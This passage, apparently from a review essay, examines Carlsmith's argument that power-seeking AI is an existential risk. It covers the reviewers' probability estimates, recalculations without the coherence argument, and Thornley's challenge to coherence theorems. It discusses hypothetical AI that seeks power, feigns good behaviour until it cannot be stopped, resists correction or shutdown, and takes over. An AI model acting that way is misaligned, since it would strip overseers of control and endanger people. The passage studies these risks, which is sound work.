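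His version of instrumental convergence connects these two kinds of misbehaviour. He argues that if some of an APS system's misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives, we should by default expect the system to seek power in unintended ways on at least some possible inputs. This is because power is useful for achieving objectives, "almost by definition", and a strategically aware planner can notice this.

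As evidence, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith admits that it isn't clear how much planning these AIs did, and the simulation seems to have been designed to test whether they would learn to use tools.

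Carlsmith describes instrumental convergence as "an empirical claim", so it could turn out to be false of the systems people actually build. The grid AI might plan cleverly to send all the electricity to town A but never consider plans that involve gaining power. Training could produce this, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see and perhaps any thinking about it. Or the AI might consider such plans and give them a very low score. Carlsmith suspects that it would be hard to get an AI that never considers them, because it would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is well equipped to see. But he doesn't claim that this is impossible or that such an AI would be irrational.

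He also discusses the objection that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He answers that this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI with greater abilities might have such easy opportunities much more often than people do. Carlsmith acknowledges that many people also refrain from seeking power because it would violate ethical constraints they value in themselves. Whether an AI would refrain for the same reason depends on what training makes it care about.

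In a footnote, he restates the argument without mentioning agency or objectives:

1. A system promotes a certain kind of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behaviour to carry over to some new circumstance.
3. In that circumstance, seeking power would promote the same kind of outcome.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power there.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the behaviour will carry over. Carlsmith finds this plausible for a system trained in enough different circumstances, but less plausible if the training also selected against observable power-seeking. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on expecting something like planning to develop.

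### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Carlsmith's arguments for the last three premises have little to do with how an AI reasons. He gives premise 4 a probability of 65%, assuming the earlier premises are true, because misaligned systems would be tempting to use and some people would be less careful than others. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and can design vaccines and win elections for anyone who rewards them properly. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power, it would be hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. But he also expects early failures to serve as warnings and companies to want to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

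Carlsmith gives 40% to premise 5 because a system that seeks power may not get it. It may need computers, money, factories or human helpers, and by then people will have better defences, including other AI systems. He thinks many competing systems could leave people without control even if no single one defeats everyone, much as chimpanzees have little say in a world that no single human rules. He gives 95% to premise 6 and says he hasn't thought about it very much.

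### Whether consistency comes back in

Under the three grades of dependence, the coherence argument has no stated role in Carlsmith's estimate, because he never argues that an AI would have to be consistent to avoid dominated strategies. But his predictions might still require an AI to be as consistent as that argument says it would be.

Carlsmith himself identifies the most likely place for this. Instrumental convergence requires predicting that a system will seek power by default in a situation where it would be planning towards problematic objectives, power would help it, and its model of the world lets it recognize that. Carlsmith tried to define his terms so that such predictions would be valid. But he warns that weaker concepts of planning might not support them, and that someone could switch between weaker and stronger concepts during the argument.

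An AI office assistant might outperform people at running advertising campaigns and understand how companies, computers and governments work, but plan each task it receives and then start afresh on the next. It could qualify as an APS system, and demand for such assistants is evidence for premise 2. Premises 4 and 5 are more plausible for a system that keeps the same goals from one task to the next and looks for ways to advance them. A reader who assigns 80% to premise 2 with the assistant in mind, then assigns probabilities to the later premises with the goal-keeping system in mind, is multiplying probabilities that apply to different systems.

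*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) relies on a stronger concept than Carlsmith's definition of planning. It matches his premises to a list of closely related claims, one of which is that some AI systems will "pursue goals consistently over long time periods". Carlsmith's definition explicitly doesn't require this.

Some stability does seem necessary. To predict that the maze AI will follow the green arrow in a new maze, we have to assume that it still wants green arrows there. The version in the footnote needs the same assumption, since a system's past behaviour is evidence about a new situation only if the system goes on promoting the same kind of outcome. But the coherence argument would not establish this assumption. An AI that wants green arrows in training and red ones afterwards can have consistent preferences that depend on where it is. Whether an objective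 survives a change of surroundings depends on how training generalizes, and Carlsmith treats it that way.

A system whose objectives keep changing has more opportunities to acquire a bad one, so instability would not always make AI safer. Instability is more of an obstacle to premise 5, which requires the loss of human power to be permanent. A system that takes over a data centre but soon drops the objective that led it to do so should be easier to stop.

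Long-term objectives aren't part of Carlsmith's definition of planning, but he says that the most clearly dangerous systems have them. Such a system has time to gain power and use it, and it can behave well for months in order to be deployed. A system with short-term objectives has less reason to do either, and may give up power once it has finished with it. Carlsmith sees two problems with building only short-term planners. People want AI for long projects, such as running companies, and developers who don't directly control a system's objectives may find it hard to keep them short-term. Both are claims about customers and training, so relying on long-term objectives doesn't make the estimate depend on the coherence argument.

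Carlsmith later made these requirements explicit in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), which lists conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him most. The AI must care to some extent about outcomes in the world, far enough into the future for power to be useful. It must also have "adequate execution coherence", which means that it carries out its chosen plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't go lacks this. Execution coherence is weaker than the coherence the VNM axioms describe, because someone who gives Allais's answers but always finishes what they start has enough of it.

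Carlsmith again expects AI systems to stick to plans because people want them to. An assistant that can't stick to a plan can't complete a week-long coding project. By 2025 he thought existing AI agents already stuck to plans, at least weakly. He was less sure how far into the future their goals would extend. He expected customers to ask an AI to help a company grow over five years, but he saw no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the unlimited future.

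### Having a reason to seek power and acting on it

The 2021 report is weaker on how an AI would weigh power against everything else it cares about. In his 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith criticized the usual argument for moving too quickly from properties such as "coherence" and "consequentialism" to the assumption that an AI would rationally try to take over the world. In the 2025 essay, he says his own report was "somewhat guilty" of this.

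Carlsmith's example in the essay is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how reluctant she is to lie and steal, and how much she fears being caught. Knowing that $10 million would be useful to her isn't enough to predict whether she will try. Shulman had made a similar comparison between cooperation and an attack that might fail, but his inequality had no separate term for what an AI would have to do along the way.

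This framework brings back part of expected-utility reasoning, because the employee compares her options partly by their chances of success. Carlsmith generally assumes that an AI gives more weight to the likelier results of its actions. This is a much weaker condition than having a consistent utility function or strictly following expected value, and he says in a footnote that he assumes neither.

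A stronger assumption would matter in some cases. In one of Thorstad's routes to catastrophe, the AI's gain outweighs the harm. But an AI might have no fixed rate for trading its own objectives against people's control over their future, and then even a very large gain would not have to outweigh the harm. The coherence argument is supposed to show that advanced AI will not have such gaps in its preferences. Without it, there is less reason to rule them out, though an AI with gaps could still choose the harmful option.

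Maximization could also matter when taking over the world is very easy. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it has many routes to choose from, it can probably find one that its scruples don't forbid. Carlsmith thinks much of the earlier literature assumed an AI in this position. A maximizer in this position would try to take over even if it only slightly preferred to on balance, but an agent content with a good enough result might not. Tarsney, who does assume that agents maximize expected utility, similarly concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. He finds that in other cases it may be impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants.

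Carlsmith's 2021 estimate doesn't assume that any AI could easily take over. The systems he describes may fail, and they may have scruples, so his probabilities for premises 3 and 4 depend on how often the desire for power outweighs those scruples. He could not learn that frequency from a proof that AI systems will be coherent.

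## 2021–2023: Carlsmith's reviewers, and how far the numbers move when support from coherence is removed

Open Philanthropy asked a group of people to read a draft of Carlsmith's report and say how likely they thought each premise was. It chose some reviewers because it expected them to think the estimate too high or too low, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Twelve of them let Carlsmith publish their answers, which appear with some of his replies in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Few were mainstream machine-learning researchers, so the reviews are not a poll of experts. But most of the reviewers put numbers on the same premises, so readers can see where they disagree and whether coherence arguments contribute to the disagreement.

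### Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the highest figure, above 77%. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Aschenbrenner (2021) answered the same Open Philanthropy questionnaire, each in a document titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel put the risk at 0.4% and Aschenbrenner put it at 0.5%.

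In the table, premise 2 concerns the incentives to build APS systems, and premise 3 the difficulty of making them practically PS-aligned.

| Reviewer | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 0.00002% | The case for instrumental convergence needs more positive argument, and disempowerment is unlikely to be permanent |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | None given | Below 0.001% | The report neglects links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI |
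| Ben Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 0.4% | Developers may find it easy to select against power-seeking |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 0.5% | People could correct misaligned systems fairly easily |
| David Wallace | 80% | 30% | 2% | Building APS systems may require understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 80% | 2% | Early failures would help people prevent large ones |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 3.5% | People have a better chance of avoiding high-impact failures |
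| Neel Nanda | 50% | 70% | 9% | The report treats decisions about deployment as too rational |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 12% | The balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI needs more attention |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 75% | 30% | The report should ask what it takes to reach a good outcome |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 65% | AI will arrive sooner, perhaps without useful warnings |
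| Nate Soares | 100% | 90% | Above 77% | Civilization will respond incompetently |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 80% | 40% | 5% | |

Soares's figures for the two premises come from a rough attempt at the six-premise version, which gave him 69%. His 77% comes from a three-premise version. Half of the reviewers put the risk at 2% or less.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their median for catastrophe was 1%. Their medians for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. (These multiply to 0.2%, but the median of a group's overall answers needn't equal the product of its medians.) They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith moved only a little towards their view, because their written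 arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Most of the disagreement lies elsewhere

If coherence arguments affect these estimates, they should do so mainly through premises 2 and 3, which concern whether people will build planners and whether they can control the planners' goals. The superforecasters gave both premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Their overall estimate is lower than his because they thought people would prevent or survive the failures. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith.

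Aschenbrenner gave premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probabilities as Carlsmith did, but his overall figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to come later than Carlsmith did, and he expected a misaligned one to emerge among many other advanced systems that could hold it in check, much as countries restrain a hostile great power. Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems doesn't help people who can no longer compete with any of them. Neither Aschenbrenner's reasons nor Carlsmith's reply depends on whether the systems have consistent preferences.

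Thorstad is the exception, since he gave premise 3 a probability of one in a thousand. Replacing his figures for premises 2 and 3 with Carlsmith's would raise his estimate 1,600-fold, but only to about 0.035%, because he also gave premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. His estimate would remain far below Carlsmith's even if he were completely persuaded that AI systems will be planners with the wrong objectives.

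### Utility and consequentialism in the reviews

None of the main objections in Carlsmith's summary of the reviews mentions a coherence theorem, the VNM axioms or utility functions, though some concern related ideas. Garfinkel and Thorstad both wanted a clearer account of planning and doubted the case for instrumental convergence. Thorstad later argued that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version of it strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

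Soares's argument about planning is the nearest thing to a coherence argument. He imagines engineers who want to design a protein factory and train a model to predict where every atom in an enzyme will be. Most of the atoms are in the middle of the enzyme, so most of the model's effort goes into predicting those, but the engineers only need to know whether a few atoms at the binding site will react with a particular catalyst. To produce a working design, a system must concentrate on the questions that affect the result. Soares calls this planning in pursuit of an objective. He compares asking for a working plan without consequentialism to asking someone to draw an accurate picture of a maze without looking at it.

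Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether this kind of planning was enough for instrumental convergence. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter without considering what else might help it survive. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, plans cleverly within the game, but this wouldn't turn into strategic behaviour elsewhere. Perhaps a system could design nanotechnology in the same narrow way. Soares agreed that finding such a system would immediately become the top priority and the best known way to save the world, but he didn't expect it to be possible.

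Soares's example supports the claim that a system capable of hard engineering will attend to consequences. The example doesn't involve dominated strategies, and a system could design a protein factory without consistent preferences about anything else. Soares had studied expected utility maximizers in his corrigibility research, and had written up Yudkowsky's argument that good planning gets in the way of correction. Coherence is therefore background support for his estimate at most.

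A commenter on the review quoted Yudkowsky's claim that coherent planning conflicts with willingness to be shut down. The commenter found the claim plausible, but couldn't understand how anyone could be more than 95% certain of it when the concepts were so confused and nobody yet knew how to build such systems.

In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith also admitted giving some probability to the whole way of thinking about AI systems as rational agents or expected-utility maximizers being "misguided somehow". His report avoids that framing, but he suspected that "similar background concepts/assumptions are sneaking in at various points". The coherence argument still has no stated role in his estimate, but his suspicion is a reason not to treat the estimate as wholly independent of that argument.

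Carlsmith had already allowed for the possibility that some crucial part of the discussion might be confused, and gave it as one reason his probabilities were lower than Soares's. A reader who lowers the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises because of doubts about expected utility may be counting some of that doubt twice.

### Garfinkel's toy car

Garfinkel agreed that for the vast majority of possible utility functions, defined over a detailed enough model of the world, the best policy involves harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubted that we can infer much from this about the systems that training will produce, and he gave premise 3 a probability of only 15%.

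His simplest example is a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and then choose among several speeds at each step. Only one path has the engine off, so for almost every utility function over the car's path, the best policy is to turn the engine on. But people who penalize the car for turning the engine on will quickly train it to stay still. Letting the car adjust its speed in much finer steps adds vastly more paths with the engine on, but it doesn't make the training harder.

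Garfinkel acknowledged that this case was about as simple as possible and gave a more realistic one. People train an AI to avoid both violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has only one such door, so the AI learns to avoid only that door and later walks through others. But it still rates all violent actions very badly, as it learned to do in training. Such an AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Carlsmith replied that the example suggested to him a hazy contrast between objectives about outcomes and objectives that work more like rules of conduct. Only the first kind seemed to him closely connected to power-seeking, and he thought his report should have been clearer about this.

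Garfinkel also had a more general worry about describing systems in terms of "objectives". He gave the example of a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and sometimes thinks about going to the gym before deciding to stay in. This person counts as a strategically aware planner under the definitions in Carlsmith's report. Garfinkel didn't think the couch potato's behaviour was precarious. It sounds precarious if we imagine producing it by balancing many objectives, each pursued with extreme force, which is like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stays put. Carlsmith replied that it is harder to build a couch potato that also outperforms people at science, hacking and political strategy. But he conceded that excellent scientists can be much like couch potatoes in other respects, so it wasn't difficult to imagine improving a couch potato's scientific abilities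 without making it seek more power.

Human evolution didn't alarm Garfinkel much either, because violence often helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for murder. He also thought that people would have to reward a long series of increasingly terrible behaviours to turn a helpful assistant into a competent conqueror. Carlsmith was more worried about rewarding good behaviour that had bad motives. An AI might acquire a problematic objective early in training, realize that its best strategy was to behave well until nobody could stop it, and earn rewards for doing so. He agreed that this was a fairly specific story, but said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

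The coherence argument could affect premise 3 here. Carlsmith wrote that some people are pessimistic about training AI to dislike bad forms of power-seeking, partly because they regard rules about *how* to achieve something as unnatural and unlikely to survive as a system becomes more capable. He said he didn't fully understand their reasons. Yudkowsky's case against corrigibility is one such reason, and it relies partly on coherence. Without the coherence argument, Garfinkel's optimism becomes somewhat more plausible. But one of Carlsmith's main sources of optimism was already the possibility that such training would work, so his 40% doesn't assume the pessimists are right.

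### The size of the fall

Let K be the claim that advanced AI will be coherent, meaning that it will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer. Anyone's estimate of the risk then has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(K) × P(catastrophe | K) + P(not K) × P(catastrophe | not K)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that withdrawing the coherence argument lowers P(K) from k₁ to k₀ and changes nothing else. Subtracting the new estimate from the old one gives

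fall = (k₁ − k₀) × [P(catastrophe | K) − P(catastrophe | not K)]

For example, someone might be 90% confident that advanced AI will be coherent, and put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate would be 19%. If rejecting the coherence argument lowered their confidence to 70%, that estimate would fall by 0.2 × 10 points, to 17%.

The fall in the risk estimate can't be larger than either of the two quantities that are multiplied to get it. If someone's confidence in K drops by 20 percentage points, their risk estimate can fall by at most 20 points, and it falls that much only if they consider catastrophe certain with a coherent AI and impossible without one.

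The formula fails if the argument also supported one of the conditional risks. Yudkowsky used coherence both to predict what AI will be like and to argue that it will be hard to correct. In the example, a reader who had accepted both points might decide that even a coherent AI would be easier to correct than they had thought, and lower the 20% to 15%. The estimate would then fall from 19% to 13.5%.

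None of the reviewers gave a value for any of these quantities. But Carlsmith and Soares published the probabilities they multiplied, so we can change one and recalculate the product. If the probability of one premise falls by a quarter, so does the product. The changed figures below are illustrative, and neither author proposed them.

| Estimate | Illustrative change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | None | 5.1% |
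| | Premise 2 falls from 80% to 60% | 3.9% |
| | Premise 3 also falls, from 40% to 30% | 2.9% |
| Soares, three premises (85%, 95%, 95%) | None | 77% |
| | The alignment premise falls from 95% to 70% | 57% |
| | The alignment premise falls from 95% to 50% | 40% |

The changes to Carlsmith's premises are probably too large, because his main reasons for the premises, such as the usefulness of planners and developers' imperfect control over objectives, don't require AI to be coherent. Reducing his estimate tenfold would require lowering the combined probability of the two premises from 32% to 3.2%, for instance with probabilities of 16% and 20%. Doubts about a theorem on preferences could hardly justify that. Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in 2022, and the smaller changes already made to his premises would reduce 10% to 5.6%.

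Soares's figure falls by more points because it starts much higher, but there is good reason to think his alignment premise would stay near 95%. For that premise to hold, he said, alignment only had to be too hard to solve in the time between one group building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying one. He didn't expect it to be harder than every technical problem humanity had ever faced. He predicted that developers who saw an AI planning to kill everyone would retrain it until the plans no longer showed up, and that they would deploy dangerous systems because a rival was about to.

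His remaining factor, the 95% chance that misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe once people deployed them, depends on how capable AI will be and how badly people will respond. He thought few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so there might be no warning. If a warning came, he expected people to waste it, as he thought they were wasting COVID-19's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

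### Why other supports cushion the loss

An author who loses one reason for a premise may have others. Suppose there are three reasons to expect goal-directed AI, like the three that Grace listed, and that they have chances of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 of being enough by themselves. These values are invented, with coherence as the 0.3. If the three are independent, AI fails to be goal-directed only if all of them fail:

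1 − (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.874, or about 87%

Without coherence, the premise's probability is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6), or 82%. It falls by only about five points, even though coherence had a 30% chance of being sufficient, because the other two supports would usually have been enough anyway. If coherence were the strongest of the three, with a 70% chance of being sufficient, removing it would leave 58%.

But the three reasons probably aren't independent. They could all depend on a shared assumption, such as that it makes sense to describe AI systems as having objectives, which Garfinkel doubted and Carlsmith wasn't sure of. Suppose this assumption has an 80% chance of being true, and all three reasons fail if it is false. To keep their overall chances at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the reasons must have chances of 0.875, 0.5 and 0.375 when the assumption is true. The chance that at least one reason holds is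 then 77%, and removing coherence lowers it only to 75%. But if the criticism of coherence also reduced confidence in the shared assumption from 80% to 50%, the figure would fall to 47%. The effect of a criticism therefore depends on whether the flaw is specific to the coherence argument or lies in the way of thinking behind all three reasons.

The supports could also work in sequence. Shah and Grace agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but doesn't explain why it has goals in the first place. If so, coherence can't make up for the failure of the other supports, and it matters most if only strong goals are dangerous. Suppose usefulness and training give an 82% chance of at least weak goals, and that weak goals have a 60% chance of becoming strong with the pressure towards coherence and a 30% chance without it. The chance of strong goals is 49%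 with the pressure and 25% without it, so removing the coherence argument halves the probability of the premise.

Carlsmith's report mostly avoids relying on coherence arguments, because its case requires an AI that plans, but not one that has become consistent. A reader who believes that only something close to a maximizer could disempower humanity should expect the probability estimate to fall further without those arguments than Carlsmith would.

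### Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

Soares also objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* premises will tend to give them probabilities near one half, so the product will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of premises. He called this mistake the multi-stage fallacy.

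According to Soares, the later stages of a forecast should often get very high probabilities. If the first few stages have already come true, whatever led the forecaster to predict them was probably at least partly right, so the remaining stages should surprise us less.

The estimate also depends on whether the argument lists what must happen for catastrophe or for survival. Carlsmith had tried stating his premises positively, so that humanity survives if any one of several things goes well. Soares replied that this introduces the same bias, because survival still needs only one success. He offered an alternative argument in which survival needs three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares said these weren't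 his own figures, but someone using them can look just as open-minded about each step and arrive at a risk of more than 77%.

Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need many things to go a certain way. For example, you are very unlikely to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, and it would be wrong to raise that probability because the prediction has several parts. He thought an argument should be divided where its real uncertainties are. If some underlying factor would make several premises true together, that factor should be a premise itself. He considered three premises close to the minimum for this argument: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He also doubted that survival needed all three things on Soares's list, because a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve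 an easy problem.

This is a good defence of dividing the argument, but it doesn't show that people condition properly when they fill in the numbers. Three reviewers had reason to think they hadn't done so themselves. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and attributed the difference partly to the multi-stage problem. Soares's rough six-premise product was 69%, lower than his three-premise figure, which he thought was probably too low already. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers came to 0.4%, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He and Carlsmith both said they were open to the idea that the structure had biased his answer downwards. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its questionnaire whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues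 that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, a claim its author is 75% confident is largely correct.

If the bias is real, losing the coherence argument would lower the estimate by more percentage points than in the recalculation, because the same proportional cut would apply to a larger number. Correlation between the premises could also make the proportional cut larger. Soares suspected that some underlying force would make several premises true together, and Carlsmith suggested, as one candidate, that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff in general". Losing an argument that Yudkowsky relied on would make this less likely, which would slightly lower the probabilities of several premises. If the probabilities of premises 2 to 5 each fell by a tenth, Carlsmith's estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.4%.

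Carlsmith also suggested a much shorter argument, which combines the probability of AGI by 2070 with the probability that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about what would follow. To use invented numbers again, if AGI has a 65% chance of arriving, MIRI has a 10% chance of being right, and the risk from AGI is 95% if MIRI is right and 3% if it is wrong, the overall risk is 7.9%. If the failure of the coherence argument halved MIRI's chance of being right, the overall risk would fall to 4.9%, a bigger proportional drop than cutting premise 2 to 60% produced. An estimate that relies on MIRI's judgement can therefore depend on coherence even if its author never mentions it. Kokotajlo's review argues for giving pessimists at least a little deference, but no published breakdown of his own 65% estimate separates this from his other reasons.

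## 2023–2026: The objection from incomplete preferences, the authors' responses, and tests on trained models

Shah accepted the coherence theorems but disputed what people inferred from them. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the theorems themselves in *There are no coherence theorems*, which he wrote on a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He rejects the opening premise of the coherence argument, that an agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues that nobody has proved this premise, and that it is false because an agent can violate the completeness axiom and still avoid dominated strategies.

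### What the cited theorems establish

Losses don't appear in the VNM theorem. Thornley reviewed the other results that writers on AI had cited to support the premise.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't yield the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | The same kind of equivalence as the VNM theorem, but with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | It doesn't involve dominated strategies |
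| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another equivalence of this kind | It doesn't involve dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it revises them by a non-standard rule | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs and doesn't involve dominated strategies |
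| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had recommended as the real argument, comes closest to supporting the coherence argument. But it assumes completeness and transitivity, two of the four axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to show an advanced AI will satisfy.

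Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's first paper. Omohundro showed that circular preferences waste resources, then treated an agent without circular preferences as if it ranked all its options in a single list. But an agent can have no circular preferences and still leave some pairs of options unranked.

### The egg, the album and the money pump

Thornley holds that completeness needs an argument, even though an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them. His reason is that an agent can lack a preference in two different ways.

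Thornley calls a lack of preference between two options a preferential gap if it persists when one of them is slightly improved. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. No utility function can represent a preferential gap, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have to be preferred to the album.

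The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed a money pump for such an agent in 1997. The agent has the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap back for a one-dollar fee. The agent has no preference between keeping the album and having the egg with a dollar less, so it may accept again. It then has the egg and a dollar less, although it could have kept both by refusing the first trade.

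The agent's preferences permit both trades but require neither. Thornley therefore suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album.

He also proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. It would keep A if it preferred A to both, so if it moves on, at least one of them is not worse than A. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out B, as worse than A, and leaving C, which the agent likes less than B. But then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, and the agent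 would have kept A.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump in which the agent's preferences compel each step. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, so an option the agent has already turned down can't count against a later one. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires. A forecast about AI needs a factual premise, that advanced systems will ignore the options they have turned down, and an AI has an obvious reason to take those options into account if doing so protects it from losses.

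One commenter pointed out that an agent that keeps track of every rejected option is using memory it could use for something else. The same commenter doubted that the policy would protect an agent from smarter opponents who could take things without offering a trade. Both points are reasons why complete preferences might be easier for a real system, though neither restores the theorem.

### Shah, Habryka and Yudkowsky reply

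Shah answered that every theorem has assumptions, and gave a short theorem of his own about an agent that puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. Suppose no series of switches can return the agent to its original world with less money. Then if it would pay to switch from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it won't pay to switch from the third to the first. Shah acknowledged that his setup assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it rules out only circular preferences, and that the coherence argument needs much more than that.

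The two agreed on almost everything else. Shah granted that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, but he thought the definition was odd. He said that people who describe a theorem in English leave out some of its assumptions, and that it is unfair to call this a major error. He still held, and Thornley agreed, that coherence theorems alone can't make the case for AI risk, but that there are plausible arguments for goal-directedness that don't need them.

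In a later summary, Thornley wrote that nobody had disputed his claim about the theorems in the year since he made it. He rejected the idea that leaving out the completeness assumption was harmless, since completeness is a large part of what the coherence argument sets out to prove. He seems right, because omitting an assumption is ordinary shorthand only when everyone accepts it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Thornley was attacking a position nobody held. He argued that an extremely powerful AI might violate the axioms only in some tiny matter that never comes up, which would make no difference to the case for risk. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim than Habryka supposed, namely that every agent that isn't a maximizer has *at least one* possible situation in which it will pursue a dominated strategy.

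Habryka also found completeness quite reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences "that doesn't seem very dumb". Another commenter suggested three. One system might leave some options unranked because ranking everything takes too much computation. Another might learn its values from people and copy the gaps in their preferences. Designers might train a third to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it always takes the default whatever it is offered. All three are easy to imagine, though the first two don't show that the gaps would last as the system became more capable.

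Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing theorem. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. Thornley said that an agent following his policy would object. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't look like a maximizer and isn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own agent could be arbitrarily powerful, as long as it had no preference between some pair of options and still had none when one of them was made slightly worse.

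Yudkowsky's last objection was that passing up free money is also a dominated strategy, but he didn't show how Thornley's agent would do that. Someone else pointed out that an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana can still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000.

### Concessions about the policy

Thornley reworded his policy after a commenter found a problem with it. Suppose an agent turns down a sure thing for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. Someone then offers it a slightly worse version of the sure thing, which is still better than what it has. The original policy would forbid the agent to accept. The revised policy applies only if the agent has learned nothing new since it turned down the first option.

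Thornley's second concession concerned transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C. It will then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it ends up with A but has lost two pennies. An agent that foresaw these trades would take A at the start. But Thornley said he had become less sure that an advanced AI would know its trades in advance, and that there might be some reason to expect its preferences to be transitive. He didn't extend this to completeness. He pointed out that an agent with complete preferences can also end up worse off than necessary if it doesn't know its trades in advance, and that in that case its mistaken beliefs are to blame.

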